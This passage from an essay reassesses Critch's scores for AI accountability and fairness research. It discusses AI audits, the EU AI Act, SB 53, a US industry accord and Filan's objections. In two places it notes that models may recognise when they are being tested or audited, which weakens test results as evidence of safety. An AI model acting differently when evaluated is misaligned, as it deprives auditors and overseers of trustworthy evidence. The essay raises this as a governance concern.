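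Krywko also reported that there is no standard for a rigorous AI audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. This is a good objection to relying on documents, but it does little to support Critch's judgement, because interviewing employees takes no new technology. Keeping auditors independent is also an old problem in every industry. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with the right to publish their findings. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law, called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would produce meaningful oversight.

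Holtman was therefore right that governments could act without waiting for researchers, but he underestimated how much they would need researchers afterwards. An auditor can confirm that a company ran all the tests it promised, but good results are weak evidence of safety if the model recognised that it was being tested.

### Are the demands good ones?

Daniel Filan thought Critch wrote as if public demands for accountability were good by default, when many are unjust or do little to prevent extinction. His examples included regulatory capture, in which established companies influence a regulator to favor them over newcomers, and regulation by people who don't understand an activity and have no interest in allowing its legitimate forms. He also objected to treating the EU as if it were the people of Europe, so he cared less about whether the GDPR existed than about whether its details served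 Europeans.

Filan conceded that outsiders should have more influence over AI companies. Nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, and outsiders may be less biased than employees about how dangerous a company's technology is.

Critch replied that he valued the GDPR as a first step. Governments had begun to decide what information companies' systems may hold about people, and could later restrict how those systems use it, for example to manipulate people. He valued fairness research, too, because it had got technical researchers thinking about fairness, even though it had not settled on the best definition, and because he thought people fight less when things are fairer. He agreed with Filan that researchers should support only legitimate demands, and that nobody should assume a demand is legitimate.

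Events in Washington seem to give the strongest support to Filan's warning about ineffective rules. PPC Land (2026) reports that a draft of the June order gave the government 90 days to review a model, but the final version allowed 30 after the industry objected. The review process is confidential, and in September a group of policy advocates asked Trump to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, complained in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets companies define their own oversight. The six companies have also agreed to develop safety standards together, and the accord raises the possibility of turning its measures into law. If that happens, the biggest companies could end up writing rules for their future competitors, which is close to what Filan feared.

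There is less evidence of injustice so far. SB 53 exempts small companies from its heaviest duties, the opposite of the pattern Filan described. Legislators have already amended the AI Act, which also gives some support to Critch's reply. They delayed the rules for high-risk systems but also banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Once a law exists, people can argue about improving it, though companies can use the same process to weaken it.

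### How far the scores hold up

Critch's score of 8 for accountability is too high if it covers only the kind of papers he listed, which had little visible effect on the new rules. About 3 would be fairer. If capability testing counts as accountability research, a 6 or 7 is reasonable, because Europe and California both built their rules around such testing and it can reveal dangers before a model's release. Fairness research probably deserves about 4 instead of 6. It has clarified what laws can require, but mostly in areas that have little to do with human extinction.

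A straight line between Critch's neglect scores gives 5.8 for accountability at the end of 2026. Researchers have made progress, but governments and companies now want auditors to vouch for models that may recognise when they are being audited, so a score of 7 still seems about right. The line gives 2.4 for fairness, which is plausible for ordinary decisions about loans and jobs, where researchers have good measures and mainly need politicians to choose between them. Critch thought fairness research aimed at helping society survive was much more neglected than the field as a whole, and it still is.
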